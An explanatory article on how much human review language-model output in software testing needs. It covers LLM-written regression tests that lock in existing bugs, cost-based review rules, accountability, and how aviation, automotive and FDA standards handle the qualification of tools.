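# Human review of language-model output in software testing: when the stakes require it, and who is accountable

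## What testers use language models for, and what review and accountability mean

Software testing means examining a program to find problems, usually before customers depend on it. In recent years testers have begun using large language models for part of this work. These are programs trained on large amounts of text that generate text, including code, in response to written requests. Within seconds, a model can draft a list of things to test, invent data, or write a script or a whole file of tests. Some of its output is wrong, and the wrong parts often look right. Human review means that a person examines the output closely enough to accept, correct or reject it. People in the field disagree about how much review is needed and who is accountable for errors that get through.

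### Testing, oracles and checks

A tester looks for problems that matter to somebody. To recognise one, the tester needs an oracle, the profession's term for any means of telling that a result is wrong. An oracle can be a written policy, a calculation done by hand, an older version of the program or a customer's complaint.

Testers rarely decide whether a product goes on sale. They report what they found, and someone else weighs it against deadlines and money. DevelopSense, the website of the testing consultant Michael Bolton, describes the aim of testing as letting others make informed decisions about whether they have the product they want. A tester's output is therefore evidence, and poor evidence does harm by leading someone else to make a bad decision.

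Much of this evidence now comes from automated tests. A regression test is a short piece of code that runs part of the product and compares the result with an expected value that someone wrote down earlier. Teams run thousands of them after every change to find out whether anything that used to work has broken. In *Testing and Checking Refined*, Bach and Bolton (2024), who together teach a method called Rapid Software Testing, don't call this testing. They define testing as evaluating a product by learning about it through experience, exploration and experiment. They call comparing an output with an expected value "checking", a mechanical process that a tool can carry out completely. Most programmers and nearly all researchers still call checks tests, but the distinction helps show where judgement is needed. A machine can make the comparison, but an oracle has to provide the expected value.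 Whether a machine may also supply that value is a harder question, and the definitions don't settle it, because Bach and Bolton reserve learning "in the fullest sense" for humans from the start.

### What testers ask of models

Researchers have tried language models on almost every part of software testing. Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues (2025) collected 130 articles on the subject in *Large Language Models for Software Testing*. The applications include generating test inputs, whole test cases and oracles, and repairing faulty programs.

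In semi-structured interviews published in 2025, fifteen software testers (six senior, five mid-level and four junior) described how they used language models at work. Eight used them to draft test cases and scenarios, seven to write or convert automated test scripts, seven to look things up or learn new skills, and five for documentation. Nine mentioned saving time, and nine mentioned output that was wrong, incomplete or inconsistent. Seven worried that their prompts could leak confidential data.

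The testers described a loop in which they state what the test is for, write a prompt, refine it until the answer improves, evaluate the answer, and keep the useful parts. One tester's rule for what to keep was "if it makes sense, you use it". This is a kind of review, but its only oracle is the tester's own sense of what looks plausible. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these practices are, and the researchers didn't claim they could. The testers were also reporting their own diligence, which nobody observed.

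They mostly spoke of chat assistants and code-completion tools. The programmer Simon Willison calls the rapid growth of coding agents the most important trend of 2025. An agent is a language model that can use tools, so it can edit files and run commands as well as produce text. It can write a test, run it and rewrite it until it passes, before a person has looked at any of it.

A tester at an online shop might ask a language model for four things in one week. She wants ideas for testing the returns page, and two hundred invented customer records because the real ones must not leave the company. She also needs a throwaway script to search a week of server logs for failed payments, and regression tests for the function that calculates refunds. Those tests will stay in the project for years and run unattended every night.

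A bad idea on the list wastes a minute of her time, and Bolton and Bach (2025), in *What Are We Thinking in the Age of AI?*, list tolerable variability as one of the conditions that make such use acceptable. Errors in the invented customer records are harder to notice. If every customer has a short surname and a single address, no test that uses the records will cover long surnames or multiple addresses. The script might skip log lines in an unusual format, and she would then wrongly report that no payments had failed. The refund tests can also go wrong, and that error needs closer examination.

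### How a test can protect a fault

Suppose a customer buys three items at €30 each with a 10% discount and returns one. She paid €27 for it, so the shop owes her €27. But a fault in the refund function takes the discount off twice, so the function returns €24.30. Unless someone finds the fault first, it will come to light when a customer does the arithmetic and complains.

The tester gives the function to a model and asks for regression tests. The model has the code but not the refund policy, so it writes a test that expects what the code currently returns, €24.30. The test passes, the nightly report is green, and the manager who reads it assumes refunds are covered. Months later a developer corrects the function, the test fails, and he has to find out whether he has broken something. An error in a test can be harder to notice than wrong results from the product, because the test reports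 success until someone corrects the code, and then it raises a false alarm.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They put small deliberate faults into the changed code and kept only those that the project's existing tests missed and that some test could in principle catch. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. Running every test on both versions gives four possible outcomes.

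| Test on faulty code | Test on correct code | Name | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The €24.30 test belongs in the second row. In one of the real examples, from SciPy, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The generated test required that error.

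The first row overstates how well the usual method finds faults in practice. Test generators of this type keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so in normal use they would discard the tests that reveal faults. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests to count them. They also followed the fault-enforcing tests through each project's later history, and 83% to 91% still protected against their fault at the end of it. Nearly all the others stopped doing so because someone had rewritten the code they tested. The projects' own tests eventually exposed the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

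These percentages apply only to code that already contains a fault that the existing tests miss, so they don't mean that one in six generated tests is harmful in general. The faults were artificial, a single model wrote the tests, and the experiment simulated a developer who accepts every generated test that passes.

The same effect appears in a milder form with real bugs. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) took 318 methods from a public collection of bugs in Java projects and had eleven models write tests from the faulty and repaired versions of each. Of the tests written from faulty code, 3.84% asserted the buggy behavior as correct and 2.98% caught the bug, compared with 0.46% and 8.51% of those written from repaired code. Faulty code therefore led models to write more tests that asserted the bug and fewer that caught it. Models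 that wrote the most bug-catching tests from repaired code also tended to write the most bug-asserting tests from faulty code. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may behave differently, but this correlation gives little reason to expect the problem to fade as models improve.

Zhao and colleagues tried having the model first write a description of what the method is supposed to do, then generate tests from that description with the code hidden. This helped but fell well short of solving the problem. Bug-defending tests fell to 2.69%, and bug-catching tests rose to 4.50%.

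However, in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), generated tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs (about 20), while the existing human-written tests caught 17.2% (about 5). The sample is small, and the setting, regression testing during a bug fix, helps the model. By then a person has worked out what the program should do, which is the information the model lacked in the refund case. Even a written statement of the intended behaviour may not be enough on its own. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) supplied one for model-written programs, along with inputs known to trigger the faults, and the corrected test suites still caught at most about 30% of the faults.

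### Levels of review

"She reviewed it" can describe very different amounts of work. Suppose the model wrote eighty refund tests and only the €24.30 test is bad.

- No review: the tests go straight into the project.
- A glance: the tester sees that the tests concern refunds, are in the right programming language and contain sensible-looking amounts. €24.30 is a sensible-looking amount.
- A sample: she reads ten of the eighty. Picked at random, the ten include the bad test one time in eight, and she still has to recognise it.
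- Running the output: all eighty pass, the bad one included.
- Reading every line: she is certain to see the figure €24.30, but reading alone doesn't tell her that it should be €27.
- Independent re-derivation: she takes the refund policy, works out each expected amount without looking at the code or the model's answer, and compares. This finds the error, provided that the policy is clear and her arithmetic is sound.

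The list isn't strictly ordered from weak to strong. Running the log-search script on logs from a day with a known failed payment might reveal more than reading the script three times, but running the refund tests reveals almost nothing about whether their expected values are right. A coverage figure, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, doesn't help much either. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) points out that a suite can reach 100% coverage without one meaningful assertion about what the program does.

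Willison asks people who contribute code to include a test that fails when they undo their change, and to try the feature by hand. The first requirement catches tests that pass whatever the code does, but it would not catch the bad refund test. If the shop's old code ignored discounts and refunded the full €30, undoing the change would make a test that expects €24.30 fail, as Willison requires. Trying the feature by hand has a better chance of catching the error, since a person who has just paid €27 may well notice getting only €24.30 back.

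A tester can also review a model's output only lightly and be open about it. James Bach writes on the website of his company, Satisfice, that if a model wrote a tool and he hasn't tested it systematically, he says he "slop-coded" it. Once he has tested it well, he says he created it. The shop's tester could label her log-search script the same way, so that readers of her report on failed payments would know how far to trust it.

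### Task, accountability, liability and blame

Suppose the €24.30 test is added to the test suite. Three months later a customer complains, and it turns out the shop has underpaid four thousand people. Asking who is responsible now involves at least four separate questions.

A developer's task was to write the refund function, and the tester's task was to test it. Tools often do parts of people's tasks, and here the model produced most of the text.

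Being accountable means having to explain the outcome and put it right. In this shop the accountable person might be the head of quality, who has never seen the test but must tell the directors what happened and get it corrected. *Principles of Responsible Work* (Bach, Bach and Bolton, 2026) uses the word "responsible" in roughly this sense, and requires a person who is competent, prepared and accountable for the service. According to the paper, people can share or delegate that position under a clear arrangement, but they can't delegate it to a tool, and whoever operates an AI agent answers for what it does. The tester operated the model, so on this account she is accountable too, and two people can owe an explanation for the same event.

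Liability means being legally required to pay or suffer a penalty. The customers will expect the company to repay their missing €2.70 each, regardless of which employee or program made the mistake. Bach and colleagues mention vicarious liability, the doctrine that makes an employer liable for what its staff do in the course of their work.

Blame is a judgement that somebody behaved badly, and it can be mistaken. The manager might give the tester one afternoon for all eighty tests and, when she says that is too little time, tell her to approve them anyway. Colleagues may then blame her because her name is on the approval. Bach and colleagues would call her a scapegoat if she had no real power to reject the work.

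None of the four follows from how much of the model's output anyone read. The tester can run her log-search script without reading it, delete it on Friday, and still owe her manager an explanation if her report was wrong. An outside contractor could re-derive every refund test by hand and owe the customers nothing.

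## The view that review should match the stakes

By the end of the week, the online shop's tester had a list of test ideas, two hundred invented customers, a log-search script and eighty refund tests, all from a language model. Many programmers and testers would tell her to glance at the ideas and spend most of her checking time on the refund tests. The software engineer Doug Slater writes in *The Optimal Amount of Slop Is Non-Zero* (2026) that "rigor should be proportional to risk." He uses "slop" to mean low-quality content that a model produces in large quantities. A speaker in a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) advised writing slop for non-critical code and reading every line of critical code.

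Slater, who holds this view, is sceptical of model-written code. He uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every day, and finds that when the requirements are clear, it regularly produces software that does what he asked. But in hundreds of sessions he has never seen it produce code he would call good, even after hostile review by a model. He admits he has shipped code without reading it, but only in a few narrow situations.

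Slater considers two objections, that code nobody has read needn't be slop and that a model can do the reviewing. His experience with Claude Code counts against both, although it is one programmer's judgement of quality and nobody else rated the code. He also argues more generally that software can behave well and still be badly built inside, and that a customer who sees only the behavior can't tell. This makes software what economists call a credence good, one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. A programmer can read the code, but in Slater's view one who leaves the reading to a model gives up that advantage over a layman. So when Slater skips review, it is because he has decided that bad code would do little harm there, not because he assumes the code is good.

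### Why not review everything

As an example of too much rigor, Slater imagines a McDonald's that frisks its customers and asks for identification before selling them a burger. This might protect the company's profits if criminal gangs stole burgers for resale, but in the real world the burgers would cost ten times as much and few people would buy them. Airports search everyone in much the same way, and passengers put up with it because the possible loss is much greater. Slater's example of too little rigor is a bank branch in *The Invention of Lying*, a film about a world where nobody has ever told a lie.

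A software team that demands full review of everything may not get it. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) reports figures from Faros AI, a vendor that tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median duration of a review rose 441.5%, and the number of changes merged without review rose 31.3%. Those teams may have changed in other ways too, so the figures don't prove that AI was the cause. They are consistent with output growing faster than the time available to review it. When that happens, some changes will go unread whatever the policy is, but a team that ranks its work by stakes can at least choose which ones.

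The low price of a model's work adds to the pressure. *The Art of Shipping Slopware* (2026), an essay on AI-written software, says human labor costs orders of magnitude more than model labor and concludes that people should never do what a model can do as well. One can accept the cost comparison without accepting that conclusion. Another eighty refund tests would cost the shop almost nothing to generate, but the tester would need as long to check them as the first eighty.

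Approving a model once doesn't settle how much review its later output needs. Doshi-Velez and Glassman (2024) argued in a comment to NIST, the American standards institute, that language models have so many possible inputs and outputs that some validation has to happen when the model is used. For example, a model that writes good tests for the login page may still misread the refund policy.

### Bolton and Bach's conditions

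Michael Bolton and James Bach give more detailed conditions for relying on a model in an October 2025 slide headed "When Can AI Be Okay?". The conditions concern whether to use the output at all, not just whether to review it, but most of them depend on how serious an error would be and how easily someone would notice it.

Bolton and Bach accept output used for inquiry, which helps people discover and analyse things, but object to output used for control, which lets people hand decisions to a machine. The log-search script is used for inquiry. If it misses a failed payment, the tester has a wrong belief that she can still correct. A script that found failed payments and charged the customers again would be used for control, and its errors would affect what customers are charged. The refund tests are used for inquiry if they only report results to the tester. If the shop's release system ships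 a new version whenever every test passes, they are also used for control, because a wrong test can affect what customers get.

Bolton and Bach's condition that nothing significant be at stake is stricter than it sounds. They define it as no risk of loss, harm or damage, and they also list wasted time, diminished value, bad feelings, copyright violation, opportunity cost and societal consequences. A tester must therefore ask whether a colleague will lose a morning or whether the model has copied somebody's work. Testers who say that nothing is at stake usually mean only that nothing in the product will break. In their November 2024 slides, Bolton and Bach used the wording "nothing's at stake", which taken literally would exclude almost everything, since even a poor test idea takes time to read. The word "significant", which they had added by 2025, allows small losses, but someone must still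 decide which losses are small.

Bolton and Bach set three conditions: low risk, low volume and easy scrutiny. They write the "and" in capitals because all three must hold. Volume matters even when each item is harmless because, they observe, people don't scrutinize a model's output when there is too much of it. Glyph's *What Is Code Review For?* puts the limit of a reviewer's concentration at about 400 lines of code. At ten lines each, the eighty refund tests total 800 lines, twice that limit.

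Test ideas meet this condition best. *Fuzzy ideas for fuzzy problems*, by Wayne Roseberry, who has worked with Microsoft's Office teams, gives an example. Roseberry gave ChatGPT a description of claims testing, which means challenging everything a maker says about its product, along with Microsoft's list of features for Word. He found most of the first answers "pablum", so he asked for ten more ideas about co-authoring, in which several people edit one document. Three of them (working offline, resolving conflicting edits and working across platforms) matched problems that he knew had been major concerns for the Office team. He thought a person might need an hour to write such a list. Getting one took him less than a minute, and rejecting it would have taken even less, so in the worst case, he writes, "you lose a minute or two".

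The ideas were easy to judge partly because Roseberry had told the model to leave out detailed steps, which contain facts that somebody has to check. He noticed the effort gradually increase as he asked for more detail on a single idea. He also couldn't tell whether a suggestion about version history made sense, though he expected that a member of the Word team would know at once. The difficulty of checking a suggestion can therefore depend on who checks it. Because Roseberry already knew what had worried the team, his example makes the model look slightly better than it should.

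When risk is elevated, Bolton and Bach ask for detailed scrutiny and "control actions by people with requisite expertise". The expert needs to know what the product is supposed to do as well as how to read code. *Why English will never be a programming language* (Slater, 2026) gives an example of an ambiguous instruction: page the engineer on call if the server is down or the response is slow and it's during business hours. This could mean that the engineer is paged only during business hours, or that an outage triggers a page at any time and a slow response does so only during business hours. A reviewer comparing a test with that sentence could approve either version. To choose correctly, the reviewer has to talk to someone who knows what the software is for.

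People qualified to review a model's changes may be hard to find. In *Vibe Coding Design Study*, ezyang (2026) answers a colleague who works on tlparse, a program for reading log files. The colleague finds it fairly easy to improve tlparse with a model, but hard to find people who know Rust, HTML or JavaScript well enough to review the changes. The colleague wonders whether the project should stop accepting changes and tell people to generate their own versions. Bolton and Bach's condition would rule out unreviewed changes only where the risk is elevated. Whether a bug in a log reader meets that condition depends on what people use the logs to decide.

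Bolton and Bach also accept model output where variation is harmless or even welcome, as when someone wants inspiration or is ready to fix the output. The shop's invented customers, for example, can have any names. But variation that is harmless in one part of an output can do harm in another. Bach recorded a failure rate of 57% in 4,080 attempts to get simple test data from ChatGPT in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

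Another of their trials shows how harmless variation can hide the harmful kind. They took a book's prompt asking a model to turn three bookings into a database table, and compared the book's answer with two fresh runs. The three versions allowed names of different lengths, which hardly matters. But one version also stored the total price as a whole number, while the other two kept two decimal places. All three bookings in the prompt had whole-number prices, so it would have taken a price such as €229.50 to reveal the difference.

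### When review pays for itself

Roseberry says that a generated idea is worthwhile only if the cost of evaluating it and the penalty for being wrong both stay within reasonable limits. A short calculation turns this into a rule. Let *p* be the chance that the output contains an error that matters, *d* the chance that review catches the error, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *c* the cost of the review.

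Without review, the average loss over many such cases is p × L. With review, the tester pays c every time, and an error still slips past her with probability p × (1 − d). Her average cost is therefore c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is the cheaper course when

c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

and taking p × (1 − d) × L from both sides leaves

**p × d × L > c**

The rule assumes that an error costs nothing to fix once found. If fixing it costs f, L − f replaces L. The rule also leaves out the time wasted on false alarms, when a reviewer rejects correct output.

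With invented figures for two of the tester's jobs, the rule gives opposite answers.

| Output | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ideas | 0.3 | 0.8 | €5 | €1.20 | €10 | No |
| Refund tests | 0.05 | 0.6 | €200,000 | €6,000 | €400 | Yes |

The model is six times as likely to make a mistake in the ideas as in the refund tests, yet only the refund tests deserve a formal review. Checking the list of ideas costs €10, which is worth spending only if a bad idea would cost at least €42 or so. Reviewing the refund tests costs €400, which is worth spending unless p, the chance of an error, is below one in three hundred. The decision to review the refund tests is therefore fairly safe even if the estimate of p is wrong.

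A wrong guess about L could more easily change the result. Repaying four thousand customers €2.70 each costs €10,800. The rest of the €200,000 has to come from costs such as handling complaints, correcting the accounts and losing customers. If the shop counted only the repayments, p × d × L would be €324 and the shop would skip the review under the rule. Whether anyone can know L beforehand and how large d is in practice are separate disputes.

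The rule also helps with how thorough the review should be. Each further step is worth taking as long as the loss it prevents exceeds its own cost. For the refund tests, again with invented figures:

| Review | d | Loss prevented | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every line | 0.15 | €1,500 | €100 | €1,400 |
| One person works out every refund from the policy | 0.60 | €6,000 | €400 | €5,600 |
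| Two people do so separately | 0.75 | €7,500 | €800 | €6,700 |
| Three people do so separately | 0.78 | €7,800 | €1,200 | €6,600 |

The second reviewer adds less than the first because both may misread the same clause of the policy. A third would cost €400 but prevent only €300 in further losses, so the shop should stop at two.

Because the rule multiplies its terms, large stakes don't make an ineffective review worthwhile. Merely running the refund tests, with d near zero, prevents almost nothing whether L is €200 or €200,000. Large stakes also don't always require reading the output. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard rarely reviews the code of a security-critical parser because he relies on other forms of verification that he says most projects can't use.

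A different difficulty is that people learn the value of p by reviewing, so a person who stops reviewing also stops learning how often the model is wrong. Willison has begun to treat his agents' work much as he would treat code from another team, which he doesn't need to look inside until there is a problem. He worries that each time a model gets something right without close monitoring, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, an essay critical of vibe coding, notes that Willison used to refuse to commit code he couldn't explain to somebody else, but admitted about a year later that he no longer reviews every line, even of production code.

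A real fall in p would justify that change under the rule. But errors like the €24.30 test can go unnoticed for months, and until then an unreviewed failure looks the same as a success. To check whether p has fallen, the tester could review a few low-stakes outputs at random, putting more effort into each than the rule would justify for that output alone, because what she learned about p would help her decide how much to review all the others.

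### Harm that cannot be undone

Averages are a suitable guide when the shop can absorb a loss and recover from it. Suppose instead that it has €150,000 in reserve, so a €200,000 loss would close it, and that it adds a batch of tests like these every month. Each batch has a 5% chance of causing that loss without review, and a 2% chance with review at d = 0.6. On average, review prevents losses worth fifteen times its cost. But if the batches are independent, the shop still has a 38% chance of closing within two years with review, compared with 71% without it.

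Review is better than no review here, as the rule implies, but the reviewed output may still not be good enough to use. The benefit of using it has to exceed the remaining risk plus the cost of checking, and a business that can't survive the loss should demand a wide margin. The shop might have people write these tests instead, although people make errors too. Or it could reduce L by paying the first fifty refunds under a new version by hand and comparing the amounts.

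Physical injury makes the calculation harder still, because someone must assign it a monetary value before the formula can be used. Whoever enters a low figure for L has already made the decision that the formula was supposed to help with. Safety standards mostly avoid this problem by sorting systems and tools into classes with fixed requirements.

The same reasoning permits a lot of carelessness where mistakes are easy to undo. Solmaz reposts a programmer's description of his current project. The programmer, who says he built the infrastructure tool Terraform, calls the project's interface "fully zero shame slop" and tells its testers so, while he concentrates on the core. Agents generated dozens of plugins overnight, and these are also bad. If the core changes, he can have agents generate them all again, paying only for the computing.

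This works as long as he is willing to throw the plugins away. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Steve Krouse recommends vibe coding for prototypes and throwaway projects. He says the worst case is a non-programmer vibe coding a large project that they intend to maintain. By then the person can't understand the code well enough to repair it, and can only ask a model for another fix.

### Losses that fall on other people

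In the refund example, the customers lose €10,800 and the shop keeps it. If none of them ever notices, the shop gains from the error, and a manager who counts only the shop's money will conclude that review never pays. The formula can't correct this, because it uses whatever value of L he enters. Bolton and Bach's list is better because it includes bad feelings and societal consequences, and they don't limit it to losses that fall on the person using the model. On that reading, L has to include everyone's losses, starting with the customers'.

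Smaller losses inside a company follow the same pattern. The test ideas had an L of €5 because one tester would waste a few minutes. If she sends the unfiltered list to twelve colleagues and each wastes as much time, L becomes €60. p × d × L is then €14.40, so the €10 check she could sensibly skip for herself is worth doing. Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues call such output "workslop" in a *Harvard Business Review* passage quoted by Willison (2025). They say it transfers effort "from creator to receiver", and the receiver has to interpret, correct or redo the work.

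The burden of review can shift to other people in the same way. Simon Højberg, whom Willison (2025) also quotes, describes programmers who only skim what a model wrote and pass it for review to coworkers, who then find functions that nothing uses and libraries that don't exist. An author who does this saves himself c, but the team still bears it, and probably bears more, since the coworkers have to work out what he was trying to do before they can say whether the code does it. A fair calculation would count that time against the author's decision to skip his own review.

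### When checking costs more than doing the work

Besides reviewing the model's output or leaving it unreviewed, the tester can write the refund tests herself. In *Teaching Claude to Be Lazy*, a contributor to the Haskell programming forum says that reviewing a change until he understands it fully and could reproduce it takes him far longer than writing it. A list of changed lines shows him only part of the surrounding program. He suspects that when other people say they review a change, they often just confirm that it does what they want and doesn't seem to break anything.

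Bolton and Bach spent 30 to 40 hours reviewing in detail another tester's demonstration of ChatGPT creating test cases and discussing testing, and they judged most of the answers poor. This was an extreme case, as examining a public claim takes more care than ordinary work. But they want review time counted in daily use too, because a model may save time generating output that the user then has to spend time critically evaluating and correcting.

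With the earlier figures, using the model's refund tests after one careful review costs €4,400, ignoring the small cost of generating them. This is €400 for the review plus a remaining average loss of €4,000 (0.05 × 0.4 × €200,000). Suppose the tester would charge €1,000 to write all eighty tests by hand. Writing them by hand is better if her chance of leaving a serious error in the set is below 1.7%, because the average loss from her errors would be less than the €3,400 difference. Above 1.7%, the reviewed model output is better. If a colleague would also review her tests, the comparison has to include his fee and the errors he would catch.

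To review the refund tests, the tester works out each refund from the policy, which is also most of the work of writing a good refund test. Slater makes a similar point about code in general, saying that the hard part is deciding what to make, not writing the code. So the model saves the tester the most effort on outputs that need little checking, and on the refund tests it may save her little more than the typing.

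Some people have reasons to do the work themselves that would remain even if the model made no errors. In *Create, Curate, or Spectate?*, the tester James Thomas (2026) places his activities on a spectrum. At one end he does the work himself because he wants control, detail and full understanding, and at the other he lets agents do it, then checks the result and accepts or rejects it. Language models have given him ideas, helped with research and let him build a user interface that he says he wouldn't have made without them, but they don't write his test notes. Writing notes can be how a tester works out what he saw, and he wouldn't get that from approving a summary. He may therefore have reason to write them himself even when a mistake would do so little harm that a glance at a model's version would be enough review.

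James Bach goes further, arguing on Satisfice that any reliance on AI for writing that carries his name undermines his credibility, however good the result. He compares a summary that is "not terrible" to a gourmet meal with a hair in it. If he is right, review cannot prevent the loss of credibility, because it comes from using the model at all. Readers who care only whether a test report is accurate would see no such loss.

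## How safety standards decide when a tool's output must be checked

Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices had to decide how closely to check a tool's output long before language models existed, because compilers, code generators and test tools also make mistakes. Their standards use a procedure in place of most of the arithmetic in the review-cost rule. The maker works out what harm a mistake in the tool could cause, then either checks the tool's output or produces evidence that the tool can be trusted unchecked. Producing that evidence is called tool qualification.

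### Aircraft: check the output or qualify the tool

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its rules for tools are in a companion document, DO-330. Neither is law, but a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), accepts them as one way to meet the airworthiness regulations.

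DO-178C sorts software into levels according to the worst failure it could contribute to. A fault in Level A software could bring down the aircraft, while one in Level D software could cause only a minor failure. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the tests cover every requirement, and higher levels have more.

A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates one of the required processes and nobody verifies its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from a user group, gives two examples. A compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the processor, normally needs no qualification, because testing the finished software also tests the compiler's output. A generator that turns diagrams into Level A source code needs the strictest qualification unless engineers review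 the code against the diagrams, in which case it needs none.

The verifier can be a tool instead of a person. DO-330 has an entry on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one, so a team could leave a language model unqualified and run a qualified checker on its output, provided the checker covers everything the model's work was meant to establish.

A tool also doesn't have to be perfect to qualify. In an order explaining the previous version of the standard, the FAA (2003) quotes the aim of qualification as confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces. So a test generator is compared with the engineers who would otherwise have written the tests.

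### Inserting an error and missing one

DO-330 sets much stricter requirements for a tool that can put an error into the aircraft's software than for one that can only fail to notice an error. The strictest qualification level has 76 objectives and the most lenient has 14. The FAA's order explains that a code generator can put a fault straight into the product, while a faulty test tool does harm only if another process has already introduced an error that the tool then misses.

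Suppose, using invented figures, that developers leave a serious fault in one function out of 100 and a test tool misses one fault in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, one function in 1,000 reaches the aircraft with an undetected fault. If a code generator puts a fault in one function out of 100 and nobody checks its output, the figure is one in 100.

A tool used for testing can still fall outside the lenient group. The FAA describes a tool that adds measuring code to a program before a test and removes it afterwards. The tool may have altered the software that will fly, so if nobody checks the program again, the FAA doesn't treat it as a verification tool.

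The FAA's list of verification tools includes a tool that generates test cases from requirements. But a language model often writes tests from the code, so a fault in the code can cause the test to miss that fault, as with the €24.30 refund test. Because the fault and the test's failure to catch it are then related, multiplying their probabilities would make the tests look far safer than they are.

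The argument is weaker still when one agent writes both the code and its tests. If a company relies on both the development and verification functions of a tool to meet or replace objectives, the order requires it to qualify the whole tool to a standard equivalent to that of the aircraft software, unless it can show that neither function's output affects the other's. Using a different model for the tests may not restore the independence. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites research on more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated, even across providers for the more accurate models.

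DO-178C also distinguishes between test tools by how much work a company wants to skip. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, says the standard requires several checks that overlap by design. A tool that turns test cases into detailed test procedures needs only the most lenient qualification level if the company relies on it just to get those procedures right. If the company also uses the tool's results to justify dropping another check, such as skipping code review because the generated tests are so thorough, the requirement rises by one level for Level A and B software.

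### Cars: impact and detection

The automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers tools in part 8 and starts with two judgements about how a team uses the tool. Tool impact (TI) is whether a malfunction could affect safety. According to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, this includes both putting an error into the product and preventing someone from finding one already there. Tool error detection (TD) is how likely the team is to prevent or notice the malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* defines three grades: TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for everything else.

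Together these give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 (high confidence) | TD2 (medium confidence) | TD3 (all other cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: cannot affect safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: could affect safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

ISO 26262 requires qualification for tools at TCL2 or TCL3, but not at TCL1. The severity of a possible accident doesn't change a tool's level. The standard grades hazards separately, and that grade helps determine which qualification methods it recommends.

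### A language model writes tests for a braking controller

Suppose a car's braking controller must release pressure within 50 milliseconds when a wheel starts to lock, but a fault in the code makes it take 80. A language model reads the code and writes sixty tests. One of them allows 80 milliseconds, so the faulty code passes that test.

The tests won't be installed in the car, so they can't put a fault into the controller, but they can miss the existing fault. That makes the impact TI2 whether or not anybody reviews the tests.

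In the first version of the example, an engineer independently works out each expected result from the requirements. She gets 50 milliseconds and finds the bad test. A colleague then goes through the requirements to find any that no test covers, because someone who reads only the sixty tests may not notice that one is missing. The Forum for Aeronautical Software similarly says that, for aircraft, verifying a test tool's output has to include confirming the activity that the tool replaced. If the carmaker can argue that this review would very probably catch the model's mistakes, it can assign TD1. The model is then at TCL1 and needs no qualification, although the review does not make it more reliable.

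In the second version, the tests go straight into the nightly run, and the carmaker uses the passing results as evidence that the controller is fast enough. Nothing else in the process would reveal the 80 milliseconds, so error detection is rated TD3. This puts the model at TCL3, and the carmaker has to qualify it for this use or restore a check.

A partial review is harder to classify. If the engineer reads six of the sixty tests at random, she has a 90% chance of missing the bad one, so even "medium confidence" would be hard to defend. The carmaker could instead leave all sixty unread and time the real controller on a test bench, using tests that somebody else wrote from the requirements. That could be enough for TD1, because ISO 26262 counts any measure that prevents or detects the error.

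TD is similar to *d* in the review-cost rule, the chance that review catches an error, but the definitions give no percentages for "high" and "medium". The carmaker makes this judgement itself, and it avoids the cost of qualification if it rates its review highly. If it overrates its review, it will assign TD1 and require no further evidence about the model.

### Medical devices: what happens if the software fails

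The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a looser scheme to the software that manufacturers use to make medical devices and run their quality systems. The FDA's current guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, was issued on 3 February 2026 and replaced a version from 24 September 2025. Medmarc's *FDA's Software Assurance Guidance Emphasizes Risk Management* describes the September version as the last substantive update and says the new one aligns the guidance with a quality regulation that took effect in February 2026.

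The guidance is not binding. It covers AI tools used in production, but not the validation of software that is itself a medical device. For example, an insulin pump maker could follow it when testing the software that runs the assembly line, but would need other guidance for the pump's own software.

The FDA classes process risk as high if a software failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, and as not high otherwise. Manufacturers have to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, such as a power cut, even when they are unlikely. A low probability of error is therefore a much weaker reason to reduce checking than it is under the review-cost rule.

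Two of the FDA's examples differ only in whether a person checks the result. In one, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line, where a qualified person inspects them before use. The wrong material might arrive, but the inspector should reject it, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the other, the software also inspects the materials. The risk is therefore high, and the manufacturer must choose checks that match the possible harm to patients. The lower rating depends on the inspector noticing the wrong material, but the example includes no evidence about how often inspectors do.

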